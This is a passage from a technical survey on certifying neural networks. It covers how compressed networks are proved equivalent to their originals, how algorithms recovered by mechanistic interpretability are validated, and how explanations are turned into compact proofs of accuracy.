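Engineers compress a network by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, or by pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons and is often followed by more training. The compressed network's outputs usually differ from the original's, so engineers can try to prove a limit on how far they differ, and then check whether a guarantee about the original allows for a difference that large.

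### Merging neurons that always agree

One kind of compression changes nothing. Suppose the first layer of a network with inputs x and y contains these two neurons:

a = max(0, 2x − y + 1)
b = max(0, 2x − y + 1)

Neurons a and b have the same incoming weights, 2 and −1, and the same bias (the fixed number a neuron adds), 1, so their outputs are equal for every input. If the network's output is 3a + 5b, we can delete b and output 8a instead.

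Merging two neurons can make it possible to merge others. Suppose the network has a second layer with these neurons:

p = max(0, a + 3b)
q = max(0, 2a + 2b)

Their incoming weights differ, but since a and b are equal, p and q are both max(0, 4a) and can be merged too.

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) generalizes this. The neurons of each layer are divided into groups, with every input and output in a group of its own. The division is a bisimulation if any two neurons in the same group apply the same simple function, have the same bias, and receive the same total weight from each group in the previous layer. In the example, p and q both receive a total weight of 4 from the group containing a and b, p as 1 + 3 and q as 2 + 2.

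The proof is a simulation argument with layers in place of program steps. If the neurons within each group have equal outputs in one layer, the same is true in the next, because only the total weight from each group matters. By induction, the merged network gives the same output as the original for every input. A checker needs to read each weight only once. Prabhakar also gives an algorithm that finds the smallest network this merging can produce. It starts by grouping all neurons in a layer that share an activation function and a bias, then splits any group whose neurons receive different total weights from a group in the previous layer.

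Prabhakar acknowledges, though, that in many networks hardly any neurons can merge. Training starts from random weights, and two neurons can merge only if they end up with exactly the same totals. The definition also misses some redundant neurons, such as max(0, x) and max(0, 2x). The second is always twice the first, so a network doesn't need both, but their incoming weights differ.

### Allowing a small error

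Prabhakar's approximate version lets the biases and total weights within a group differ by up to δ. If δ is 0.2, a neuron with an incoming weight of 0.8 can merge with one whose weight is 1.0, and the merged neuron can use either weight. A third neuron with a weight of 1.2 could merge with the second, but all three could not merge because the first and third differ by 0.4. Different merges may therefore produce equally small networks.

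If each layer introduces a new error of at most c, Prabhakar's argument bounds the error after k layers by

c · ((2r)ᵏ − 1) / (2r − 1)

Here r is the number of neurons in the widest layer multiplied by the largest weight. With 50 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.5, r is 25, so every layer multiplies the earlier error by 50. After six layers the bound is over 300 million times c. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is too weak to be useful. It is calculated as if every weight were as large as the largest one and no errors cancelled, so the real error may be tiny.

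Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, define approximate bisimulation through the outputs alone. Two networks f and g are approximately bisimilar with precision ε on a set of inputs X if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X

Despite its name, this definition compares only the networks' outputs, not their internal values, so the networks can have different numbers of layers. To calculate ε, Xiang and Shao join the two networks into a larger one that runs both side by side and subtracts their outputs. An existing tool then calculates the range of the difference.

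Xiang and Shao tested the idea on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a weak left turn. It has six layers of 50 neurons. They replaced 27 of these networks with versions that had two layers of ten neurons, then checked whether the smaller networks satisfied a safety property by a margin of ε.

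In 18 cases they did, which proved the property for the original networks too. The other nine cases remained undecided. In three of them, the original network was unsafe. In the other six it was safe, but ε was at least 0.037, compared with at most 0.025 in the settled cases. For one settled network, checking the original directly took 94 seconds and checking its replacement took 0.2 seconds. However, calculating ε is an additional step that requires analysing a joined network containing the original.

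### Carrying the difference through the layers

The simplest way to compare two networks is to calculate the range of each output and subtract. This can be very imprecise because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 0.99x, with x between 0 and 10. The outputs lie between 0 and 10 and between 0 and 9.9, so from the ranges alone, f(x) − g(x) could be anything from −9.9 to 10. The actual difference is 0.01x, which never exceeds 0.1.

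Differential verification keeps this information by following the difference itself. Let u and v be the two networks' activations before a layer, and let d = u − v. After each network has applied its own weights and biases, the difference is

(W₁u + b₁) − (W₂v + b₂) = W₁d + (W₁ − W₂)v + (b₁ − b₂)

The first term carries the earlier difference forward. The other terms come from changes to this layer's weights and biases, which are usually small after quantization. Suppose the next layer multiplies by 2 in f and by 1.98 in g. The formula limits the difference to 2 · 0.1 + 0.02 · 9.9 = 0.398, which is the true maximum. The separate ranges would allow a difference of 20.

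ReLU neurons make the difference between two networks harder to track because they replace negative inputs with zero. If the inputs to two corresponding neurons are always positive, the difference stays the same, and if both are always negative, it becomes zero. If either input can be positive or negative, the analysis usually has to approximate the difference.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that represents the possible values as zonotopes. In a zonotope, each value is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the example above, x is 5 + 5e, so f(x) − g(x) is (5 + 5e) − (4.95 + 4.95e) = 0.05 + 0.05e. Even subtracting the two outputs therefore gives the right range, 0 to 0.1.

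The subtraction becomes loose when ReLU neurons need approximation. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output is within 0.25 of 0.5z + 0.25. The zonotope represents this error with a new unknown. For two identical neurons in two networks, the new unknowns are independent, so subtracting the approximations allows a difference of up to 0.5 even though the true difference is zero. VeryDiff avoids this by also tracking the difference in a third zonotope, which starts at zero and stays there if the networks are identical.

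### When a guarantee survives compression

Suppose someone has proved that, for every input x in some region, network f scores the correct class c at least m higher than any other class. This m is a certified margin. Suppose also that each score from the compressed network g differs from f's by at most t. For any other class p,

g_c(x) − g_p(x) ≥ (f_c(x) − t) − (f_p(x) + t) ≥ m − 2t

If m is greater than 2t, the compressed network also chooses c throughout the region. The same argument can carry a guarantee from the compressed network back to the original, because t limits the difference in both directions. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way with a pruned network.

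Take a margin of 0.35 and a compression step that changes each score by at most 0.1. After one step, the margin is still at least 0.15. After a second such step, each score may differ from the original's by 0.2, and the lower bound on the margin falls to −0.05. The certificate no longer covers the network. The scores could, for example, change as follows:

| Network | Correct class | Other class |
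|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| After one step | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| After two steps | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The network may still be right after two steps, because the second change could cancel the first or move both scores in the same direction. Comparing the final network directly with the original may therefore give a smaller t and restore the guarantee. Compiler passes can be chained without this loss because refinement is exact.

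Comparing a compressed network with the original is useful only if the original has its own certificate. The original is usually larger and harder to verify. If the compressed network is small enough to verify directly, there may be no reason to involve the original. The comparison makes more sense when the original is already certified and engineers want several compressed versions of it.

### Agreement where the original is confident

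VeryDiff can check three kinds of equivalence over a region of inputs:

- ε equivalence: the outputs differ by less than ε.
- Top-1 equivalence: both networks choose the same class.
- δ-Top-1 equivalence: both choose the same class whenever the original's confidence is at least δ, where δ is at least 0.5.

Two networks can produce close outputs and still choose different classes. If one scores two classes at 0.51 and 0.49 and the other scores them at 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the networks choose different classes. Teuber and colleagues prove that Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as ε equivalence and the standard problem of verifying a single network. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

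They also found that tracking the difference between the two networks does not help prove Top-1 equivalence. When the original network's two highest scores are almost equal, even a tiny difference can reverse their order, so a bound on the difference cannot rule out a change of class. Over a large input region, Top-1 equivalence is usually false, because pruning changes the predicted class of some inputs.

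The confidence requirement in δ-Top-1 equivalence excludes these near-ties. Networks usually calculate confidence with a function called softmax, which makes the ratio between two classes' confidences equal to e raised to the difference between their scores. If class c has a confidence of at least δ, every other class p has at most 1 − δ. It follows that

f_c(x) − f_p(x) ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9, the gap is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. By the margin argument, the compressed network chooses the same class as the original if none of its scores differs from the original's by more than 1. The original's confidence provides the margin, so the margin doesn't need separate certification. But the conclusion is weaker, because both networks could choose the same wrong class even when the original's confidence is high.

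In tests of ε equivalence on ACAS Xu and its pruned versions, VeryDiff proved 150 cases, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On networks that recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, VeryDiff proved 352 cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN. The input regions for these networks allowed small changes to all of an image's pixels or larger changes to a few. α,β-CROWN was better at showing that networks were not equivalent, finding 110 counterexamples on the MNIST networks, compared with 62 for VeryDiff.

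Teuber and colleagues also tested δ-Top-1 equivalence on networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks have to respond very quickly, so pruning is attractive. The input regions were much larger than for the digits, with sizes measured in standard deviations of the data. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18, and where both succeeded, VeryDiff was typically over 300 times faster. For three networks, however, neither tool could prove agreement except where the original network's confidence was at least 99.99999%, so those guarantees covered very little.

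VeryDiff's advantage can shrink when the two networks' weights differ more or the analysis has to approximate many ReLU neurons. Athavale and colleagues also built on the method for their global robustness proofs.

### Reusing the original's proof

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) verifies the compressed network directly instead of measuring how far it differs from the original. It uses the proof for the original network to save time.

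To prove a property, their verifier searches for an input that violates it. It divides the search by which ReLU neurons are active, meaning their input is positive. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, so the verifier has to rule out many at once. Suppose the network's input x lies between 0 and 1 and a neuron receives x + 0.5. This neuron is always active, so the verifier can skip every combination in which it is inactive. Other contradictions involve several neurons. A minimal unsat core is a contradictory set of neuron states that would stop being contradictory if any state were left out.

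MUC-G4 saves the cores from the original network's proof and checks each one against the compressed network. If quantization changes the 0.5 to 0.4, the neuron still cannot be inactive, and the verifier can skip the same combinations. If further training changes it to −0.1, the core no longer holds, and the verifier has to search those combinations.

A successful search proves the property for the compressed network itself. The old proof affects only how long the search takes, so no margin is lost, and engineers can repeat the process after each compression step. But engineers first have to run the verifier on the original network to produce a proof they can reuse.

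Quantization left most of the old proofs intact. In the ACAS Xu tests, at least 90% of the cores still held in every case, and verification was on average 14.1 times as fast as starting from scratch. Pruning invalidated more cores. Li and Li trained eight small networks on handwritten digits, the largest with two layers of 100 neurons or 12 layers of 15, and removed 20% of the connections. They checked each network against changes of up to 0.1 to four images. At least 80% of the cores survived in about half of the cases, but at most a fifth survived in one case in six. Verification was on average 9.2 times as fast, although three cases became much slower.

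Li and Li measured these speedups against a basic solver they wrote for the experiment, and they acknowledge that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. They suggest combining MUC-G4 with a stronger verifier, which might change the speedup.

### Certificates for most inputs

A single input on which the two networks' outputs differ by more than ε makes ε-equivalence impossible to prove. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) therefore requires the outputs to differ by at most ε on at least a share γ, such as 99.99%, of the inputs in a region.

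Like VeryDiff, SimCert tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer. Pruning can leave the two networks with different numbers of neurons, so SimCert restores each deleted neuron with a constant output of zero to make the layers line up. The analysis produces two linear functions of the input, and the true difference always lies between them.

The next step is to bound how often these functions go beyond ε or −ε. SimCert assumes that the input values vary independently and, in the usual case, that all values in the region are equally likely. It then applies Bernstein's inequality. For a random quantity Z with mean μ and variance σ² that never strays more than M from its mean,

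P(Z − μ ≥ s) ≤ exp(−s² / (2σ² + 2Ms/3))

An earlier method, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of Z but not on its variance. The two networks behave so similarly that the variance is often small, and Bernstein's inequality then gives a better bound.

Even the better bound can be far below the true proportion of similar inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees similarity for 13.9% of inputs and Bernstein's for 23.6%. But the upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, so the outputs are similar for at least 78% of inputs. The inequalities are useful because this direct calculation, which is easy with one input variable, is harder with thousands.

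The largest networks in the experiments classify small colour photographs and have five layers of 2,048 neurons, or roughly 20 million weights. The team pruned them by 1% to 15% and allowed 30 randomly chosen pixels out of 1,024 to vary. With 5% pruning and ε = 0.075, NeuroDiff, an older tool that covers every input, guaranteed similarity for changes of up to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. SimCert reached 0.37 by allowing exceptions for 0.01% of inputs. Its gain over NeuroDiff ranged from 9% to 20% across the four levels of pruning.

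Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the inputs come from. If a sensor adds random noise, one failure in 10,000 may be acceptable. An attacker would search for the inputs that fail, and the certificate does not limit how much the two networks can differ on those inputs.

SimCert works only for feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its results to the next. Li and colleagues leave transformers, which include most language models, to future work. Language models also have up to thousands of times as many weights as the photograph classifiers. A comparable certificate for a quantized language model would need a suitable region of inputs, and it is much less clear what counts as a small change to a sentence than to a pixel.

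## Matching a network to a readable algorithm

A short algorithm recovered from the weights would be a better source than another network, because people can read it and prove things about it. Researchers still have to show that the network follows the algorithm.

### Four conditions for a match

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four conditions that a recovered algorithm should meet. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a way of analysing programs that replaces exact values with simpler descriptions, such as "positive" for 7.

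The method divides the network into components, such as layers, and the algorithm into the same number of steps h₁, …, hₙ. For an input x, let aᵢ be the network's activation after component i and vᵢ the algorithm's value after step i. An abstraction map αᵢ turns an activation into a value the algorithm could have after step i, and a concretization map γᵢ turns a value into an activation. Let Rᵢ be the rest of the network after component i, so Rᵢ(aᵢ) is the network's answer.

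Each condition must hold for every i, with probability at least 1 − ε when x comes from a chosen distribution of inputs:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(aᵢ) = vᵢ |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(aᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(vᵢ)) = Rᵢ(aᵢ) |
| Component replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)))) = Rᵢ(aᵢ) |

Prefix equivalence compares the network's activation with the value the algorithm produces when run from the beginning. Component equivalence tests one step at a time by reading a value from the previous activation, applying that step of the algorithm and comparing the result with the next activation. The replaceability conditions require the network's answer to stay the same when the algorithm replaces either everything up to component i or that component alone.

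Component equivalence closely resembles the step condition of a simulation relation. If we relate each activation to the value that α assigns to it, the condition requires the two to stay related when the network and the algorithm each take one step. A simulation proof establishes this for every pair of related states, but component equivalence may fail with probability ε. Researchers have to estimate ε from samples. If they test n random inputs and find no mismatch, they can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/n. As with SimCert's certificates, the result holds only for the chosen distribution of inputs.

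### How component errors add up

Suppose every component satisfies component equivalence with an error rate of at most e. If the algorithm and the network agree after component i − 1, then αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁) = vᵢ₋₁. If component i also matches its step, then

αᵢ(aᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)) = hᵢ(vᵢ₋₁) = vᵢ

and they still agree. They can therefore disagree after component i only if they already disagreed before it or component i fails to match. The probability that at least one of two things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

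P(disagree after i) ≤ P(disagree after i − 1) + e

If each component has an error rate of at most e, the error after component i is at most i · e. With 50 components and an error rate of 2% each, the bound on the final error is 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the failures were independent, the guaranteed rate of agreement would be only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A compiler proof can have any number of steps because e is zero for each step.

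Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar bound for replaceability only under much stronger assumptions, including that every component of the network is invertible. They therefore recommend measuring the prefix conditions directly.

### A network that checks logical formulas

The team tested the conditions on a small transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Setting x₁ to true satisfies both of these example clauses. The team's formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

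The recovered algorithm has three steps. The first half of the network parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second half, 34 neurons respond to particular assignments of true and false that satisfy the formula. The last step outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. This brute-force method is feasible because five variables have only 32 possible assignments.

The team measured these error rates, given as upper limits at 95% confidence:

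| Condition | List of clauses | 34 neurons | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The list of clauses matched for every test formula, if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause. The description of the neurons was less accurate, with at least one neuron wrong for up to 18.2% of formulas. Most of these errors did not affect the answer, because the last step needs only one active neuron and several neurons can recognize the same formula. Adding the component errors would give an upper bound of 18.6% on the final error, but the measured error was 1.3%.

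These figures are for a description that uses small decision trees, in which a neuron may respond to one assignment unless another also satisfies the formula. A simpler description, in which each neuron responds to any of a few assignments, was wrong about the neurons for up to 30.9% of formulas, but its final answers differed from the network's for at most 0.3%. Someone who compared only the answers would choose the simpler description, even though it fits the neurons worse.

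The team also tested a damaged version of the algorithm, in which each clause in the list had a 1% chance of being replaced with a random one. With ten clauses, this affects almost a tenth of the formulas. The final prefix error rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. The component errors of the later steps did not change, because those tests start from the network's own activations.

Their other example was a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. In earlier work, Nanda and colleagues had concluded that it treats numbers as angles. It represents a and b by the sines and cosines of multiples of 2πa/113 and 2πb/113, and combines them with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then chooses the answer c that maximizes

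Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All the cosines equal 1 when c is the correct answer.

Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatch in their tests, which puts the error rate below 0.034%. However, the algorithm's intermediate values are continuous, so the team had to decide when two of them count as equal. For the middle step, the team treated two values as equal if both led to the same answers. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the estimated error rate was 100%. The algorithm therefore predicts the network's answers much better than its exact activations. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so one could test every pair instead of estimating the error rate.

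### Changing the network to test the algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a recovered algorithm by making corresponding changes to it and to the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general definition. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let ω translate each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. For every permitted intervention i, the requirement is

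τ(Run(network with i)) = Run(algorithm with ω(i))

An intervention might set a neuron to a fixed value, for example. The following network, simplified from one of theirs, takes four inputs that are each 0 or 1:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 - x4)
h4 = max(0, x4 - x3)
p = max(0, h1 + h2 - h3 - h4)
q = max(0, h3 + h4 - h1 - h2)
output = p + q
```

The proposed algorithm computes B1, which is true if x1 = x2, and B2, which is true if x3 = x4. It answers "yes" if B1 and B2 are equal. A network output of 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no". The translation reads B1 as true if h1 = h2, and B2 as true if h3 = h4.

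For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B1 is false and B2 is true, so the algorithm answers "no". In the network, only h1 is active, and the output is 1, which also means "no". If we replace the values of h1 and h2 with those from a run on (1, 1, 0, 1), where both are 0, the output becomes 0, or "yes". Making the corresponding change in the algorithm, setting B1 to true, also changes its answer to "yes". Researchers call this copying between runs an interchange intervention, and they score an algorithm by how often its answer matches the network's after such changes.

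Full causal abstraction requires the network's intermediate values to correspond to the algorithm's, even in combinations that no ordinary input produces, but researchers usually compare only the final answers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for such tests, notes that only the answers are available in most experiments. As Palumbo and colleagues point out, the usual score therefore does not directly check that the intermediate values match.

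Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a claim about a network by making changes that should not affect the output if the claim is true. If the neurons h1 and h2 represent only whether x1 = x2, replacing their activations with those from any other input that gives B1 the same value should leave the output unchanged. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) does leave it unchanged. The claim that these neurons represent x1 fails the test. It implies that the activations for x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x1 = 1, x2 = 1 are interchangeable, but swapping them changes the output.

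This method has a similar gap. Suppose a network stores 1/x for a positive number x, but the proposed explanation is that it stores x. Causal scrubbing replaces the stored value with one from another input that has the same x. Since 1/x is then the same too, nothing changes and the wrong explanation passes. Interchange interventions cannot distinguish storing x from storing 1/x either. The error could matter outside the tested range, because a network that divides by x would fail at x = 0.

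Prefix equivalence can detect the error if the abstraction map must be linear, since no linear map turns 1/x into x for more than two values of x. If the map is unrestricted, the wrong explanation passes this test too, because the map can compute the reciprocal itself.

### Abstraction maps that are too flexible

Philosophers faced this difficulty long before modern neural networks. An early proposal was that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states in the right order. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, and Geiger and colleagues note that these arguments convinced many philosophers that stricter criteria were needed.

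*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for neural networks. A researcher uses an invertible map to translate an activation into new variables, replaces some of them and translates the result back. If the map may be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, even when the researcher intervenes on the intermediate variables.

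The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible answer results from some activation. Under the first assumption, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activation. It can then compute the algorithm's answer after the intervention and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer, which exists by the second assumption. Because the map itself can compute the algorithm's answers, we can't learn how the network works from a perfect score.

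The team also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm chooses the answer by checking the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, it perfectly matched models from Pythia, a family of language models for research, even when the models still had random weights and could not do the task at all.

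The untrained models would fail a certification of behaviour immediately, because their ordinary answers are wrong. The danger is greater for a network that answers correctly in tests, because people might take a high score as evidence that it follows the algorithm and expect correct answers on other inputs too.

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training, at about the time the model learned the task. But there is growing evidence that networks represent some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. The team found no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

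Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. The flexible map performed poorly when the names in the test sentences differed from those in its training sentences. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose part of a language model's activation consists of two numbers. The first is −3 if a sentence is about a man and 3 if it is about a woman, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the next verb, which is "is" if the number is negative and "are" if it is positive. The numbers are (−3, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (3, −1) for "The woman next to the counter". The model correctly continues both with "is".

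A researcher now picks the diagonal direction (1, 1) and copies the woman sentence's position along it into the man sentence. This adds 3 to both numbers and gives (0, 2), so the model writes "are". The intervention suggests that grammatical gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the model does not connect the two. The team found misleading features of this kind in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high score under interventions is necessary but not sufficient.

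In a compiler proof, the relation between two programs can also contain calculations, such as g · i + 3 = r2 in Necula's table for GCC. But the validator has to prove that the relation always holds, so a relation that only fitted a sample of runs would fail. Validators also usually limit the relation to simple equalities between variables, registers and memory, which makes it hard to hide a computation in the relation.

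### Several algorithms for one network

Even with strict rules for the map, a network can match more than one algorithm. "Exclusive or" is true if exactly one of x and y is true. One can compute it as

(x or y) and not (x and y)

or as

(x and not y) or (y and not x)

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute this function, then searched for every possible explanation. The search found 85 parts of the network that could each compute the function perfectly without the rest. Each part could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. A separate search started from two candidate algorithms and found that both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, in 159 ways altogether.

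The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number was lower when one network was trained to compute several functions at once, perhaps because such a network has less spare capacity.

Larger models have the same problem to some extent. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that small changes to the training settings can also change which algorithm a network learns for modular addition, and that some networks run several imperfect algorithms in parallel.

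Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two published explanations of the same model that propose contradictory mechanisms. They suggest preferring explanations that are simple and hard to vary, meaning that small changes would make them fit the data less well or become more complicated. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone can settle the choice, and ask whether it is reasonable to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network.

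A certificate of behaviour is still valid when several sources fit the target, if the proof covers every input. For example, `return 55` correctly translates both a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 and a program that multiplies 5 by 11. The validator only has to check the target against the source the programmer chose, so nobody needs to know which source is the "real" one.

When a network is matched to an algorithm only on sampled inputs, the choice between algorithms that fit can matter a great deal. If x is larger than y in every test, "subtract the smaller number from the larger" and "subtract y from x" fit equally well, but they give different results whenever y is larger.

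### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They call two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To test this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then ask whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. If f is the share of comparisons in which they do, the score is

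1 − |2f − 1|

The score is 1 if the variant is closer only half the time, which suggests that the networks use the same algorithm. It is 0 if the variant is always closer.

They first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task in RASP, the language that Tracr compiles, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and one that looked for duplicates.

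Sun and Toneva then compared language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had also found that the two families do the task differently. A Pythia model with 160 million weights appeared to use the same algorithm as one with 2.8 billion, so researchers might only need to study the smaller one.

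However, a high score is statistical evidence about one task and does not show that two networks give the same answer to every input. The larger model may fail on sentences that the smaller one handles. An algorithm recovered from the small model could still serve as a source for the large one, but people would have to check the large model against it separately.

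## Turning an explanation of a network into a proof

Tests on sampled inputs can show how often an explanation agrees with a network, but they cannot rule out failures on untested inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses explanations of small networks to prove lower limits on their accuracy over all possible inputs. The explanation makes the proof shorter because it suggests which inputs can be treated together and which parts of the network hardly matter.

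### A bound computed from the weights

The theorem to be proved has the form

accuracy of M ≥ b

where M is a particular trained network and b is a number. The proof has two parts. One is a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network M′ with the same architecture,

C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′

Running C on the weights of M gives b, and the record of that run completes the proof. This resembles a proved translation validator, since people prove the general argument once and then run C on each network. The argument is short compared with the run, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

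A program that always returns 0 meets the requirement, but its bound is vacuous. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but this is feasible only for tiny tasks. A compact proof gives a useful bound with much less computation than trying every input.

To save work, C calculates only the parts of the network that the explanation covers. Researchers often test an explanation by replacing the unexplained parts with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, but Gross and colleagues use the values that would do the most harm. As in the margin argument for compressed networks, C counts an answer as correct only if its lead in the explained part is larger than any change the unexplained part could make. Otherwise C counts the input as an error, even if the network gets it right. The bound therefore holds even when the explanation is bad, though it may be weaker.

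### The largest of four numbers

The team trained 151 networks, each from different random starting weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the networks answered 99.92% of them correctly on average. Each network is a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP layer, and it gives its answer at the last position. Three things determine that answer:

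- the attention scores, which decide how much weight each of the four numbers receives
- the copying path, which turns the numbers that receive attention into scores for the 64 possible answers
- the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without using attention.

According to the explanation, the networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input (12, 50, 48, 20), the 50 gets 92% of the total weight, about 12 times as much as the 48. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but the largest of the four numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

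Trying every input takes about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, operations. For the first shortcut, Gross and colleagues prove that, because attention calculates a weighted average, a network that answers certain simple inputs correctly must also answer more varied ones correctly. For (12, 50, 31, 20), C only has to check inputs that end in 20 and otherwise contain just 50, 20 and either 12 or 31. Three numbers describe each simple input: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations, so the team calls this the cubic proof. It assumes the least favourable order for the numbers and takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input.

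An even shorter proof, the sub-cubic one, has to avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. It considers two at a time and assumes the worst about the third. For example, the direct path depends on the last number and the copying path on the largest. Instead of adding their effects for every pair, C finds the most harmful effect any last number could have and uses it with every largest number. These are the average results for the 151 networks:

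| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder treatment of the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The networks are the same in every row. The shorter proofs simply fail to confirm many answers that are in fact correct.

The averaging step shows how much a small change to the proof can matter. Suppose C needs the minimum of f + g, where

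f = 10y and g = z − 10y

with y equal to 0 or 1 and z equal to −0.1 or 0.1. The sum is just z, so its minimum is −0.1. If C minimizes f and g separately, it gets 0 from f (at y = 0) and −10.1 from g (at y = 1). The total of −10.1 is far too low because y cannot have both values at once. The remedy is to take the average of g over z, which is −10y, and move it into f. Now f is always 0, g is z, and the separate minima add up to −0.1. This step doubled the sub-cubic bound at almost no extra cost.

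The proofs also work for longer lists. For networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, the cubic proof established average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. Trying every list of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

However, the task has an exact specification, and a single line of ordinary code can perform it. Most of what people want from a language model has no exact specification and can't be done in a line of code.

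### Structureless noise

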